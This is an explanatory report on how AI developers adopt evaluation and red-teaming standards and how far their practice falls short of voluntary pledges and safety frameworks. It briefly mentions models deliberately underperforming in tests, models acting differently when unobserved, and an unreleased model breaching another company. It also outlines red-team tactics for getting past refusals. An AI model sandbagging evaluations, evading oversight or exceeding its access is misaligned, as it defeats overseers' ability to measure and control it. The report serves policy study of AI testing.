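# How AI developers adopt evaluation and red-teaming standards, and where practice falls short of them

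## What evaluation and red-teaming standards are, and what adopting one involves

Companies that build advanced AI models test them to learn whether a model could help someone do serious harm and whether its safeguards work. Since 2023, governments, industry bodies and the companies themselves have used pledges, contracts, technical documents and laws to set out what this testing should include. A standard, in this report, is any written, shared statement of what a developer must test, how, when or with whom, or of how it must report the results, whether or not it is backed by law. Most of these standards concern frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, and most are voluntary and recent. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report on outside testing by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of these companies, describes its members' current practice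 and notes that prescribed standards "do not exist at this time".

### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or tends to do, with a stated method and a reported result. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Its staff ask the model three hundred questions about failed virology experiments, mark the answers, and compare the score with that of working virologists. Ideally, they test a version with reduced safety training, because refusals lower the score even when the model knows the answers. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report from the Frontier Model Forum, lists keeping such "low-refusal" versions for assessment among its good practices.

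Red-teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries and try to make a model or its safeguards fail. The company now switches the safeguards back on and pays a few biologists and security specialists to get past the refusals. They pose as vaccine researchers, split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, and switch languages, then list the methods that worked. An empty list is harder to interpret, because the safeguards may be good or the team may have had only two days. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the term more broadly as any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation.

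Organizations differ on whether "evaluation" includes red-teaming. The Frontier Model Forum counts expert red-teaming as a type of evaluation, while NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes adversarial probing from its best-practice document on evaluations. A company that reports having "evaluated" a model therefore may or may not mean that anyone red-teamed it.

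An audit is an outside check of a company's claims and practices against stated criteria. An auditor of this same company does not need to use the model. She compares the dated logs of the virology test and the contract with the red team against the policy in which the company promised both the test and red-teaming before release, and reports whether the company did them. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar process called "confirmation." Outsiders may re-run selected tests, especially those with results near a decision threshold. They may review the method, for instance by checking whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to build a weapon or only a grasp of general microbiology. Or they may review the reasoning that led from the results to the decision to release. The Forum separates confirmation from "robustness" work, in which outsiders choose their own methods. The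 distinction is useful because a company can pass a confirmation exercise with tests that were too easy, unless the reviewers examine the method as well as the record.

### Standards for testing, for reporting and for running the process

Some documents set out how to test a model. One American example is the draft NIST AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced in January 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body within NIST that tests advanced models, wrote the draft. It covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that software gives to a model and scores. Its guidance extends from choosing an objective and a benchmark to running the test and analysing and reporting the result. CAISI took comments until the end of March and appears not to have issued a final version. The guidance is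 voluntary. CAISI acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective and recommends them mainly where time, expertise or money is short.

A second NIST draft, from August 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for an organisation to build its own assessment instead of using a uniform test. That suits a hospital or a bank with unusual needs, but it is less useful for comparing two developers, since both could follow the method faithfully and produce results that are not comparable.

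The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), published in November 2025, applies an existing series of software-testing standards to AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* will cover red-teaming, including how to choose attacks, plan an exercise and report findings. The committee registered that project only in April 2025, and the German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, still lists it as a work item. In April 2026, Singapore proposed a further volume to make benchmarking and red-teaming of generative systems more reproducible, according to MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* (2026). That volume, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, is so far a working group's draft.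 Developers therefore have no finished ISO/IEC standard for red-teaming to follow. Once published, such standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

Unlike NIST and ISO, which supply instructions for testing, MLCommons, a non-profit engineering consortium, supplies the tests themselves. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, scores a system's answers to prompts in twelve hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and indiscriminate weapons. MLCommons keeps a set of the prompts hidden. Two volumes of the ISO/IEC series cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples of standardised testing, but no developer has to run them.

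Fewer documents are devoted to reporting. One is the Forum's "Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations", an issue brief that has no legal force and that the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page dates to March 2025. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* gives a clearer picture of good reporting. It lists what an assessment should disclose: the system under test, the tools it could use and the software around it, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. Such details can reverse a finding. For example, a model may fail a biology task when it relies only on its memory but pass the same task with a web browser. Yet NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* found in autumn 2026 that the reports developers publish when they release a model, usually called system cards, can give little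 detail about how the results were produced. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an association of evaluators, told NPR that transparency was "quite poor overall right now".

Standards for running the company's process cover the organisation around the test, not the test itself. They deal with who is responsible, what records staff keep and when managers review them. The main example is ISO/IEC 42001, which MLCommons describes as the first standard for an AI management system. It is finished and in use, but its companion guide, ISO/IEC 42003, is still in preparation. It too is voluntary, though a company can seek certification and show the certificate to customers. Certification is good evidence of orderly management but rather weak evidence that the biology test was any good. Frontier developers also write their own process documents, such as safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published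 policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a capability threshold. The threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards.

Somebody still has to turn general texts into specific requirements that an assessor can mark as met or unmet. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, to do this. Appia has not yet published its specifications.

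### The Frontier Model Forum and its report on capability assessments

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum describes itself as an industry-supported non-profit with three tasks: identifying best practice and supporting standards, advancing research, and sharing information among companies, governments and academics. Its *Membership* page still lists only those six companies, so xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. The Forum's papers are useful because they come from firms that do this testing every few months, but their weakness is that the firms are describing themselves.

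*Frontier Capability Assessments* is the Frontier Model Forum's fullest account of how a developer should decide whether a model has a dangerous ability. It sets out a sequence of increasingly demanding assessments. In the first, a relative assessment, staff compare the new model with an older one on standard benchmarks. If the new model scores consistently lower in biology than one the company has already judged safe to release, they can stop there, usually within days. Inferring safety from lower scores works for models well behind the frontier, but it becomes less reliable as a model nears a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark may accompany a large gain in practical ability.

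A model that cannot pass this way goes on to a bottleneck assessment. Experts identify a step where would-be attackers tend to fail, such as hands-on wet-lab work, and staff test whether the model can help a novice complete it. If the novice still performs far below expert level with the model's help, the company concludes that the step remains an obstacle. For models near a threshold, the assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. The experts may have picked the wrong step. The Forum also points out that an attacker could combine two models that each fail alone.

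Threat simulation relies least on such guesses. The developer recruits novices, gives some of them the model and the others ordinary online resources, and has both groups attempt harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of an attack. The difference in their success rates is the model's "uplift". The Forum considers this the most direct measure widely available and the most costly. It suggests running such studies periodically to gauge the general level of risk, rather than for every release.

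Its advice on timing depends on who could misuse the ability. An ability that helps poorly equipped criminals becomes a serious risk only when the model is widely deployed, so testing shortly before launch may be enough. Earlier tests are needed for autonomous or deceptive behaviour, and for abilities that a hostile state would steal the model to get, because these can do damage while the model is still inside the company. The version tested should be the same as the one the company will release, or very close to it.

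The organisational advice shows most clearly what adoption requires of a company, because setting up a team that can delay a product takes longer than signing a standard. The Forum reports that most developers keep the people who assess a model separate from the people who build it. It also describes giving testers enough computing power and reliable access, writing a plan before the test starts so that nobody can change the pass mark afterwards, and naming a decision-maker, separate from the assessors, who has the authority to stop a release and formal responsibility for the remaining risk.

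The report's value as a standard is doubtful. Nearly every practice comes with "developers may" or "some developers", so a company could leave out most of them without contradicting the text, and the Forum leaves how much capability is too much to future work. Its April 2025 judgement that models underperforming on purpose in tests did "not yet appear to be a significant risk" also looks dated. By autumn 2026 NPR was quoting Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher who fears that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, was more reassuring in the same article, saying he sees fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks to pursue long-term goals.

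### Who takes part, and six questions for any standard

Developers hold the model, the computing power and the results, and everyone else depends on them for access. Governments now run tests too. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them pre-deployment (before a model's release), and that developers frequently gave it versions with weakened safeguards. (The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, the name used in Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.) There are few external evaluators, meaning testers or examiners from outside the developer. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told NPR there were a few dozen such organisations worldwide.

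Customers can ask for test results before they buy. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports evaluation at the procurement stage for the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government. Insurers also have reason to want test results, but there is little evidence that they use them. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) claims that evaluation results increasingly inform underwriting, but this is one small group's assertion in a consultation.

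Six questions bring out what any of these parties can actually expect from a given standard.

| Question | What a full answer would contain |
|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | A list, a size threshold or a definition that outsiders can apply |
| What triggers a test? | An event or date, such as a release, internal use or a jump in ability |
| What must the test contain? | The risks, the methods, the time allowed and the version of the model |
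| What does the developer publish? | Results, methods and failures, with a deadline |
| Who checks? | A named body with access to records |
| What follows a breach? | A specific consequence and someone able to impose it |

Suppose a company pledges, "We will carry out external red-teaming before every major release." The company decides which releases are major, so an upgrade to an existing product may not be covered, and a model that only its own engineers use is not a release at all. The testing could take place as late as the evening before launch. The pledge doesn't specify which risks to test for, so an afternoon spent eliciting insults would count as much as three months of work on pathogens. It also doesn't require the company to publish anything or to arrange for anyone to check that external testers took part. If the company broke the pledge, the only consequence would be embarrassment,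 and only if someone found out.

A compliance gap is the difference between what a company says or appears to do under a standard and what it does. Vague wording can allow a gap even when the company breaks no promise. For example, a developer could meet a vaguely worded red-teaming commitment by giving one contractor two days with an early version of a model and keeping the findings private, though most readers would have expected something else.

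A stricter draft might require that, before any model above a stated size reaches customers or wide internal use, an evaluator the company did not pick gets twenty working days with the release version, tests it for biological and cyber misuse, and publishes its own report. A regulator could inspect the dates and fine the company for missing them. The twenty days are based on AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted. NPR reports that AEF-1 treats at least that long as often necessary for an independent evaluation.

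Developers become subject to standards like these in four ways. A company can pledge publicly to do certain things, which puts its reputation at risk if it doesn't do them. It can sign a contract that requires testing for a particular customer, insurer or partner, who can sue or withhold payment if the testing isn't done. It can let a government institute or a private evaluator examine the model, so that someone outside the company has seen the evidence. Finally, a public authority or an industry body with power over its members can penalise the company for failing to test or for misreporting the results.

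## The 2023 White House commitments and how well companies kept them

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first big public pledge on AI testing on 21 July 2023, after talks with the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

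Some of the sixteen companies train frontier models, while others mostly sell software built around models, but all signed essentially the same eight commitments. These cover red-teaming, information sharing, the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), reporting of flaws by outsiders, labels for AI-made content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

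### The red-teaming commitment

The first commitment is to internal and external red-teaming of models or systems. The full text, which OpenAI republished on its own site, says that the companies will develop a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for all major public releases of new models within scope, and that they will draw on independent domain experts. The regime must give "significant attention" to five areas:

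- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model that makes it easier to develop or use a weapon;
- cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- the effects of a model's interaction with other systems and its use of tools, including control of physical systems;
- the capacity of a model to copy itself;
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

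The companies also promised, in the first commitment, to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in transparency reports. The sixth commits them to publishing such a report for every significant new public release within scope, including the safety evaluations they ran and the results of adversarial testing. They may withhold details of dangerous-capability evaluations that would be irresponsible to disclose.

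According to the White House fact sheet, the companies would test their systems "before their release", but the red-teaming commitment itself sets no deadline for testing. It also sets no minimum for testing hours, number of testers or level of access, and it doesn't provide for anyone to check compliance or for any penalty.

### Which releases the scope clause leaves out

Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. It doesn't say how to measure overall power, so it is unclear whether the commitments cover a model that is better than these at coding but worse at biology.

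The word "current" is also ambiguous. If it means July 2023, the threshold stays at roughly the level of GPT-4 and the clause covers more releases each year. Nearly every flagship model now exceeds that level. If it means the day of each release, the clause covers only a model stronger than everything else on the market, and a company whose models are always second-best would never have to test them under the clause. The clause probably covers Meta's Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, under the first reading but not the second, since OpenAI's o1 was stronger overall.

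Some releases fall outside the pledge on either interpretation. LLaMA 2 was already public when Meta signed, and it was weaker than GPT-4. Meta still reported testing it: when Fortune (2023) asked how open release fitted with the company's promise to protect model weights, a spokesperson replied that its own experts and "select external partners" had helped to test the model. The pledge also excludes a small, cheap version of a flagship model if it doesn't outperform the frontier, even if far more people use it. It excludes models for internal use too, and perhaps updates, because the detailed red-teaming duty applies to public releases of "new models".

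The September signatories agreed to a different clause, set out in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), which covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This makes more sense for a company like Cohere or Salesforce, which might otherwise never have released a model within scope. But it still exempts models less powerful than the company's own best. A company that launches a large model in March and a smaller one in June has to red-team only the March model, even if the June model has weaker safeguards. It is unclear whether the seven July signatories also adopted the new wording.

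### How Wang and colleagues turned the pledge into scores

The fullest assessment of whether the companies kept their commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored all sixteen signatories. The pledge has no criteria for judging whether a company has done enough, so the researchers wrote their own. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the text, and scored every company on each one, making 480 decisions in all.

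Two researchers scored every item separately and had to back each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 items, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the pledge's ambiguous wording.

Companies could earn points only for material they had published themselves by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, technical reports, model cards, policies and bug-bounty pages. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis did not count. The researchers searched by hand, then used Perplexity, an AI search service, to look for documents they had missed. For indicators about a specific model, they scored each company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI and Command R+ for Cohere.

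Three of the indicators concern red-teaming:

- *Internal red-teaming.* The company had to distinguish its internal work from external work and show that the internal work covered at least misuse, societal risks and national security.
- *External red-teaming.* The company had to disclose a structured exercise devoted to external red-teaming and describe what the outside experts did.
- *Coverage.* The company's red-teaming had to address every risk area on the pledge's list.

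A bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who find and report flaws, did not count as external red-teaming, and the pledge covers bounties in a separate commitment. Adobe, for example, earned a point under that commitment because its bounty covers its Firefly image generator, but it earned no points for external red-teaming.

The scoring could be strict. Salesforce stated publicly that it had carried out two external red-teaming exercises, but Wang and colleagues' criterion required a description of a structured exercise and of the outsiders' part in it. They could not tell from the statement how Salesforce had organised the exercises, so they gave it 0 for external red-teaming. Salesforce also reported 19 internal exercises and got 0 for those, because nothing it had published showed that they covered the three required areas.

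### What the scores show

The average overall score was 53%. On red-teaming alone it was 35%, or 17 points out of a possible 48.

| Company | Joined | Overall score | Internal red-teaming | External red-teaming | All listed risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
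| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| IBM | Sept 2023 | 53% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nvidia | Sept 2023 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Salesforce | Sept 2023 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohere | Sept 2023 | 43% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Palantir | Sept 2023 | 37% or 47% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale AI | Sept 2023 | 37% or 40% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Adobe | Sept 2023 | 37% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
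| Stability AI | Sept 2023 | 37% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some results have two figures because the paper's text and tables disagree. Palantir's higher score seems to come from three points for protecting model weights, which the scorers gave it by default because they did not consider it a frontier developer. Those points would also explain why the average for weight security is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body.

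Default points also affect other parts of the scoring. A company whose flagship model makes no images or audio got all four points for labelling AI-made content, which raises its total by 13 percentage points even if it took no action. I would therefore not read much into a ten-point gap between two companies in the lower half.

The gap between the top six companies and the other ten is harder to dismiss. The top six are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and they average 74%, against 41% for the rest. Membership itself earns two of the 30 possible points, both for information sharing, but this explains only a small part of the difference. July signatories also did better than September ones, at 69% against 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories' business practices already fitted the pledge better.

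Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering every listed risk. Amazon and Meta had published no evidence of red-teaming for self-replication or for the effects of tool use. Google did not get the point because of tool use, and Microsoft did not get it because of self-replication. The scorers may have been more lenient with Anthropic. Their published explanation for giving it the point mentions national security, weapons risks, and trust and safety, but not tool use.

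Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI published results from adversarial testing. Google described three types of external testing of Gemini but not their findings, and Amazon, Apple and Meta also described only their methods.

### The DEF CON exercise

Eight companies received a point for external red-teaming. For four of them, Cohere, Nvidia, Stability AI and Scale AI, the only reason given is that they took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, held in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. Participants attacked leading generative models on a platform built by Scale AI, which called the event the largest red-teaming exercise to date. Anthropic, Google and Meta also took part, but they could point to other outside testing as well.

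The challenge was an example of public red-teaming. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's real-world effects, describes this as members of the public probing a system under controlled conditions. They need no training in adversarial testing, and they may find failures that specialists would not think of, for instance in another language or culture. This makes public red-teaming a good supplement to expert work, but it is a poor replacement for the "independent domain experts" in the pledge, because a convention crowd probably includes few people who can judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work.

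A bigger problem is that the DEF CON event took place a month before Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI signed, so the pledge did not yet apply to them. It also predated Command R+, Nemotron-4 340B and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the flagships on which the study scored Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI, so nobody there could have tested those models. The study gave Cohere a point for joining a public event in 2023 but gave Salesforce none for two external exercises of its own. Without the four DEF CON points, only a quarter of the signatories would have met the criterion for external red-teaming.

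### What the study can't tell

Wang and colleagues state that a score of 0 means they found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did no testing. They add that, apart from the sixth commitment, on public reporting, the companies never promised to make such evidence public.

The first commitment includes a promise to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures, so a company that red-teamed a model within scope but published nothing about how it did so kept only half of the commitment. Companies have a better excuse for not publishing details of how they secure model weights, since those details could help a thief.

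Yes-or-no scoring also hides how much work a company did. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), published in January, just after the cut-off, describes the experience of Microsoft's red team with more than 100 of the company's products. Microsoft has one point for internal red-teaming, the same as a company would get for properly testing a single model.

The study also scores each company's flagship model whether or not the pledge covered it. For Microsoft it chose Phi-4, a small model that was well behind the industry frontier when it came out. Under the scope clause in the July wording, Microsoft may not have had to red-team Phi-4 at all. The scores are therefore a much better measure of how much evidence each company offered the public than of how many promises it broke.

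### The companies' own account, and whether the pledge changed anything

The companies had given a more favorable account a year into the pledge. For *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024), MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done. Inflection declined to comment, and the other six said that internal and external testers probed their models.

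Some companies gave details of their testing. OpenAI said a separate preparedness team tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic said experts at Britain's AI Safety Institute had tested Claude 3.5 before launch, and METR, a research non-profit, had made an "initial exploration" of its ability to act autonomously. Google described internal red-teaming on elections, societal risks and national security. Microsoft had worked with NewsGuard, which rates news sources, on the risk of abusive deepfakes from its image tool. Meta said it had evaluated Llama 3 for risks involving weapons, cyberattacks and child exploitation.

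The magazine rated progress on testing "good". But Amazon and Microsoft, which had told the magazine that outsiders tested their models, both scored 0 for external red-teaming in the later study. Wang and colleagues found no relevant public evidence from Amazon. Microsoft had written about building external capacity without making clear whether outside experts had red-teamed its models. Both companies may well have been telling the truth, but readers could not have confirmed it from their published documents.

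Reviewers whom MIT Technology Review consulted also had doubts. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted independent researchers to have broader access to the models. Brandie Nonnecke of UC Berkeley said the companies were "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated". Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, who later co-wrote the scoring study, wanted evidence that the measures reduced risk. He also questioned whether the pledge had prompted those measures, which the companies might have taken anyway.

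In the week the White House announced the commitments, the law firm WilmerHale's client note *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) described red-teaming as something many AI companies already did. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) examined six exercises, at least three of which concerned models released before July 2023: DeepMind's Gopher, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, so there is no baseline. The pledge may have encouraged later signatories to start red-teaming, or made it harder for any company to stop, but the published evidence can't separate those effects from what the companies would have done anyway.

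A better-designed pledge would have made it easier to tell whether companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that each signatory publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what it did for each commitment and what it changed as a result. Anthropic comes closest, with a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each of its public commitments, though this is still the company's own account. Salesforce and Meta also issued statements, but the researchers rejected parts of both. For example, Meta counted its public model documentation as information sharing, though the pledge covers public reporting separately.

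### After the change of administration

In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which had expanded on the commitments. The commitments had never depended on the order, and Wang and colleagues write that they were "not undone". Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker lists their status as "adopted" in its entry *Voluntary Commitments to US Government from Companies developing Artificial Intelligence Systems*.

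The companies are probably still formally committed. They said they intended the pledge to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force, but they did not specify which country's regulations would count or who would decide. The Biden White House had promised to keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, and no successor appears to have taken on that task. The White House fact sheet is now archived and labeled as historical material "frozen in time", and the Accord that companies signed with the Trump administration in 2026 is a separate document.

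## The Seoul commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks

The White House pledge listed risks to test for but did not specify what a company should do when a test goes badly. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to decide for itself how to respond to bad results, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

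Nine of the sixteen are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. Four more joined later: 01.AI and MiniMax from China, and Magic and Nvidia from the United States. The UK government added newcomers to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

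### What the companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text of the commitments. The signatories agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless they reduce it, explain how they chose those thresholds, and describe their safeguards. They went further than the White House pledge by agreeing not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risk below the threshold.

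The companies also reaffirmed nearly every item on the 2023 list of good practices, including internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats". But the wording on outside testing is weak. Risk assessments "should consider" outside evaluations as appropriate, and a company must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part, so it can keep this commitment by disclosing that they don't.

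The commitments cover general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The July 2023 wording covered only models more powerful than the frontier, so models that equal the best are now included. A model slightly behind the best is still excluded, and the company that built it decides how it compares. The commitments assign nobody to check compliance and set no penalty for violations. Companies can withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the benefit, though they should still share it with trusted bodies such as their home government.

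### Who published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks when the other companies signed the Seoul commitments. In early 2025, METR, the group that first proposed such frameworks, listed the status of all twenty signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Status in early 2025 | Original sixteen | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic |
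| Draft only | xAI | |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax, Nvidia |

IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies just after the deadline. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the group found that six companies had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. In its press release, The Midas Project (2025) named Meta, Mistral and xAI among those that had not fully met the commitments. Meta had a framework by then, so the group was evidently judging what the documents contained as well as whether they existed.

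Nvidia and xAI published their frameworks later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in December 2025: nine from American companies and one each from Cohere, G42 and Naver. None came from China or Europe. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In July 2026 it still found no published framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai), and it urged Mistral to publish a full one. Under the European Union's code of practice, companies supply their frameworks to a regulator, so Mistral may have written one that the public can't see.

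DeepSeek and other Chinese firms have made their own AI Safety Commitments, which mirror the Seoul text and are described in a Carnegie article that METR's list links to. But neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, which did not sign in Seoul, has published a framework either. One defence is that Chinese companies must already follow binding national rules, so the Future of Life Institute briefed its reviewers on those rules. The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba some credit for the regulatory environment, but called deferring entirely to the government "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI.

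### How a framework works, step by step

A framework is built from if-then rules. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) borrow the logic from industries such as aviation and nuclear power: if measured risk reaches a set level, measured protection has to reach a matching level, and a company that can't manage that should pause. OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons are an example.

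A company starts by working out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by coaching a novice through making a known pathogen, and then tracks the capabilities this would require. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could carry out the whole synthesis of a regulated or novel threat without human intervention.

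Staff then test the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to see how useful the model was to novices, measured how well it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. Testers have to bring out the model's full ability, because a weak attempt produces a low score that can make a dangerous model look safe. METR found that only seven of the twelve frameworks committed to doing this, and that those from Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI did not. All but Cohere, Nvidia and xAI said when or how often they would test.

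The result determines which safeguards OpenAI must apply. It may not deploy a model rated High until it has reduced the risk enough, and it must have suitable security while developing the model. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power.

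OpenAI applied the rules to its cyber category in August 2026. After several days of internal tests on Astra, a model it was preparing for release, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It had not shown that Astra was at that level, but under a cautious reading of the framework, being unable to rule it out was enough to apply the rules. OpenAI paused a significant number of workloads related to Astra and to cyber research until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It also halted one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. The framework was probably not the only cause of these steps, which came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached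 another company, Hugging Face.

The episode also showed that a framework can quickly become outdated. OpenAI is rewriting the document, much of which dates from 2023, because its models are now approaching or crossing levels that were hypothetical then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

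### What a threshold compares the model with

Whether a model crosses a safety threshold can depend on the baseline against which a company measures the model's help to a would-be attacker. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. All three baselines stay fixed as technology improves. If a company compared each new model with whatever was already on the market, including rival chatbots, each release might add only a little help, and the industry could move from harmless to dangerous models without any model crossing a threshold.

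Meta's framework seems more exposed to this problem. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which a model hardly does if a competitor already sells one that can do the same thing. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken collectively over time.

Even a fixed baseline leaves a lot to judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is one of the more exact. Its models cross it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly involve automated research. Under Anthropic's definition of doubling, if normal progress multiplies effective computing power by nine in a year, doubled progress multiplies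 it by 81, the equivalent of two years' normal growth. But the company must still estimate how fast AI would have progressed without the automation, which nobody can observe directly.

### What triggers a new assessment

Anthropic's current rules, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), tie its main safety document to the calendar. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and its riskiest internal ones. These reports do not accompany each release, though the company still issues system cards. Two events require an extra analysis between reports:

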